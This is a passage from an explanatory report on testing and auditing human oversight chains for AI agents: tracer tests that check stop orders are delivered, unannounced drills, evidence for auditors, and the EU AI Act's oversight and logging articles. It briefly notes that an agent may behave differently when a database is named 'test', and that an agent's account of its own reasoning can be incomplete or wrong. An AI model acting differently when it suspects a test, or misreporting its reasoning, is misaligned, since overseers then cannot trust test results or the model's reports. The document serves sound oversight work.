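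Testers therefore need to check the stages in between, which is easier if the planted condition contains a distinctive detail. If it sets a limit of 47 minutes and the agent receives "a short time", some stage has paraphrased it. A message can also arrive word for word and still be wrong. A stop order for request 17 might arrive intact but attached to request 18, so testers should check the request number as well as the text. The laboratory's scientists had to watch for a similar error, in which labels were off by one video frame because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, yet the resulting graph could look plausible.

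This was observational fieldwork, so it can't show how often correct results hide faulty methods. Passi and Singh's related point about repetition applies to any chain. A single success shows only that an agent can sometimes do a task, so it has to succeed repeatedly to show that it's reliable.

### Testing under real conditions

Staff who know when a drill is due will watch their inboxes for it. If OpenAI's 2:42 am email to Services Australia had been part of an announced drill, somebody would probably have been ready to read it.

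Office hours from nine to five, Monday to Friday, cover only 24% of the week. If the company spreads 60 trials evenly over the week, about 46 will fall outside those hours. To claim separately that the chain fails less than 5% of the time outside office hours, the company needs 59 successful trials in that period. If it ran only three, a chain that loses 30% of withdrawals made outside office hours would still pass all three about a third of the time.

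The company should also run trials on busy days, because a test in which the overseer has nothing else to do would miss the difficulty of switching tasks. For example, the Dagstuhl seminar's group on autonomous driving considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of vehicles and has to interrupt other work when one needs help. The trials should not themselves cause an overload, though. In the earlier queue example, a reviewer already receives 18 requests an hour, and one extra test request an hour would double the average time to a decision.

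If tests are unannounced, staff may mistake a real emergency for a drill. The company can tell them that tests happen but not when, and ask them to treat every stop order as real. One person should know the schedule and be able to cancel a test if a real incident begins. An AI agent may behave differently if the dummy database has "test" in its name, so the tester should give it an ordinary name.

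Test results go out of date too. A new model may write summaries that drop more conditions, and a new rota may leave Sunday nights uncovered. After any such change, the company should repeat at least some of the trials before relying on the old figures.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor often has to judge a chain from its records, sometimes after an accident. An article from Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, distinguishes between what a policy requires, the mechanism that makes it happen and the evidence that it happened. A record that someone approved an action is weak evidence of a review, because it may not show what information that person had or whether they evaluated it independently. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly treats organisational charts as weak evidence, and recommends evidence that includes a named reviewer, that person's authority,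 the events that trigger an intervention and the escalation route.

For a layered chain, the auditor should ask for:

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every version of the assessment, with its author and time | The latest version may differ from the one in force when someone acted |
| The exact text each stage received, and when | A link to the record opens today's version, not the one the reader saw |
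| What the acting party read immediately before acting | It shows which approval and conditions the action relied on |
| Proof that each stop order reached the acting party | The deletion software's report, checked against the database's own log, is much stronger than a receipt from the ticketing system |
| The name, time and reason for each override | Without them, an override looks like a lost message |
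| Results of all tracer tests, including abandoned ones | A company could otherwise report only its successes |

The auditor should choose the cases, and some should start from withdrawals of approval. In a sample of completed deletions, a lost withdrawal is easy to miss because the agent's records show a valid approval and nothing else. Tracing a withdrawal forwards, as in the second pass of the mapping exercise, shows where it stopped. The auditor should also check that the logs' clocks agree. If one log puts the withdrawal at 10:01 and another puts the deletion at 10:02, a two-minute difference between the clocks makes it unclear which came first.

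Complete logs can be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite Magentic-One, a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. They suggest that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They warn against relying on an agent's own account of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong. They also advise organisations to make access to logs and independent assessment a condition of adopting an agent, because a supplier may be less helpful once something has gone wrong.

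### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on oversight and logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

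| Article | What it requires | Delivery of judgements between stages | Freshness of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | No rule | No rule |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | No rule | No rule |
| 26 | Competent overseers with authority, and logs kept for at least six months | No rule, though organisations must report risks to outside parties | No general rule |

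None of the three articles covers how one overseer should pass a judgement to another, requires confirmation from the acting party or limits how long an approval stays valid. The European Commission's *Article 14* does require a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt, and it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably argue that a system fails the effectiveness requirement if stop orders don't reach it, but the wording gives a company little idea of what to test.

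The closest thing to a rule on how current a judgement must be applies to police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images or other biometric data. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they may in some cases request authorisation up to 48 hours after they start. If the authority refuses, they must stop "with immediate effect" and delete the data. The article doesn't specify how the refusal should reach the officer using the system, or who should confirm that the search has stopped.

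The logging rules are similarly general. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list of things to record. The list covers the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but not what those people saw. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for judgements that stay in use for years, like the old classification of the Minab site. A sensible rule would keep the evidence for at least as long as anyone can act on the judgement.

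Many chains fall outside these articles. For example, an agent that tidies a company's databases would probably not count as high-risk, so adopting such checks would be up to its owner.

Technical standards may eventually add detail. The draft from ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, lists human oversight among the events that trigger a log entry, but how quickly logs must be accessible depends on the use case. The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on events that help organisations monitor the systems they use. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that neither standard was final.

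The ISO/IEC draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Tracer tests are a practical way to find out. If a tester who knows the right answer can't reconstruct a trial from the logs, an investigator is unlikely to be able to reconstruct an accident from them.
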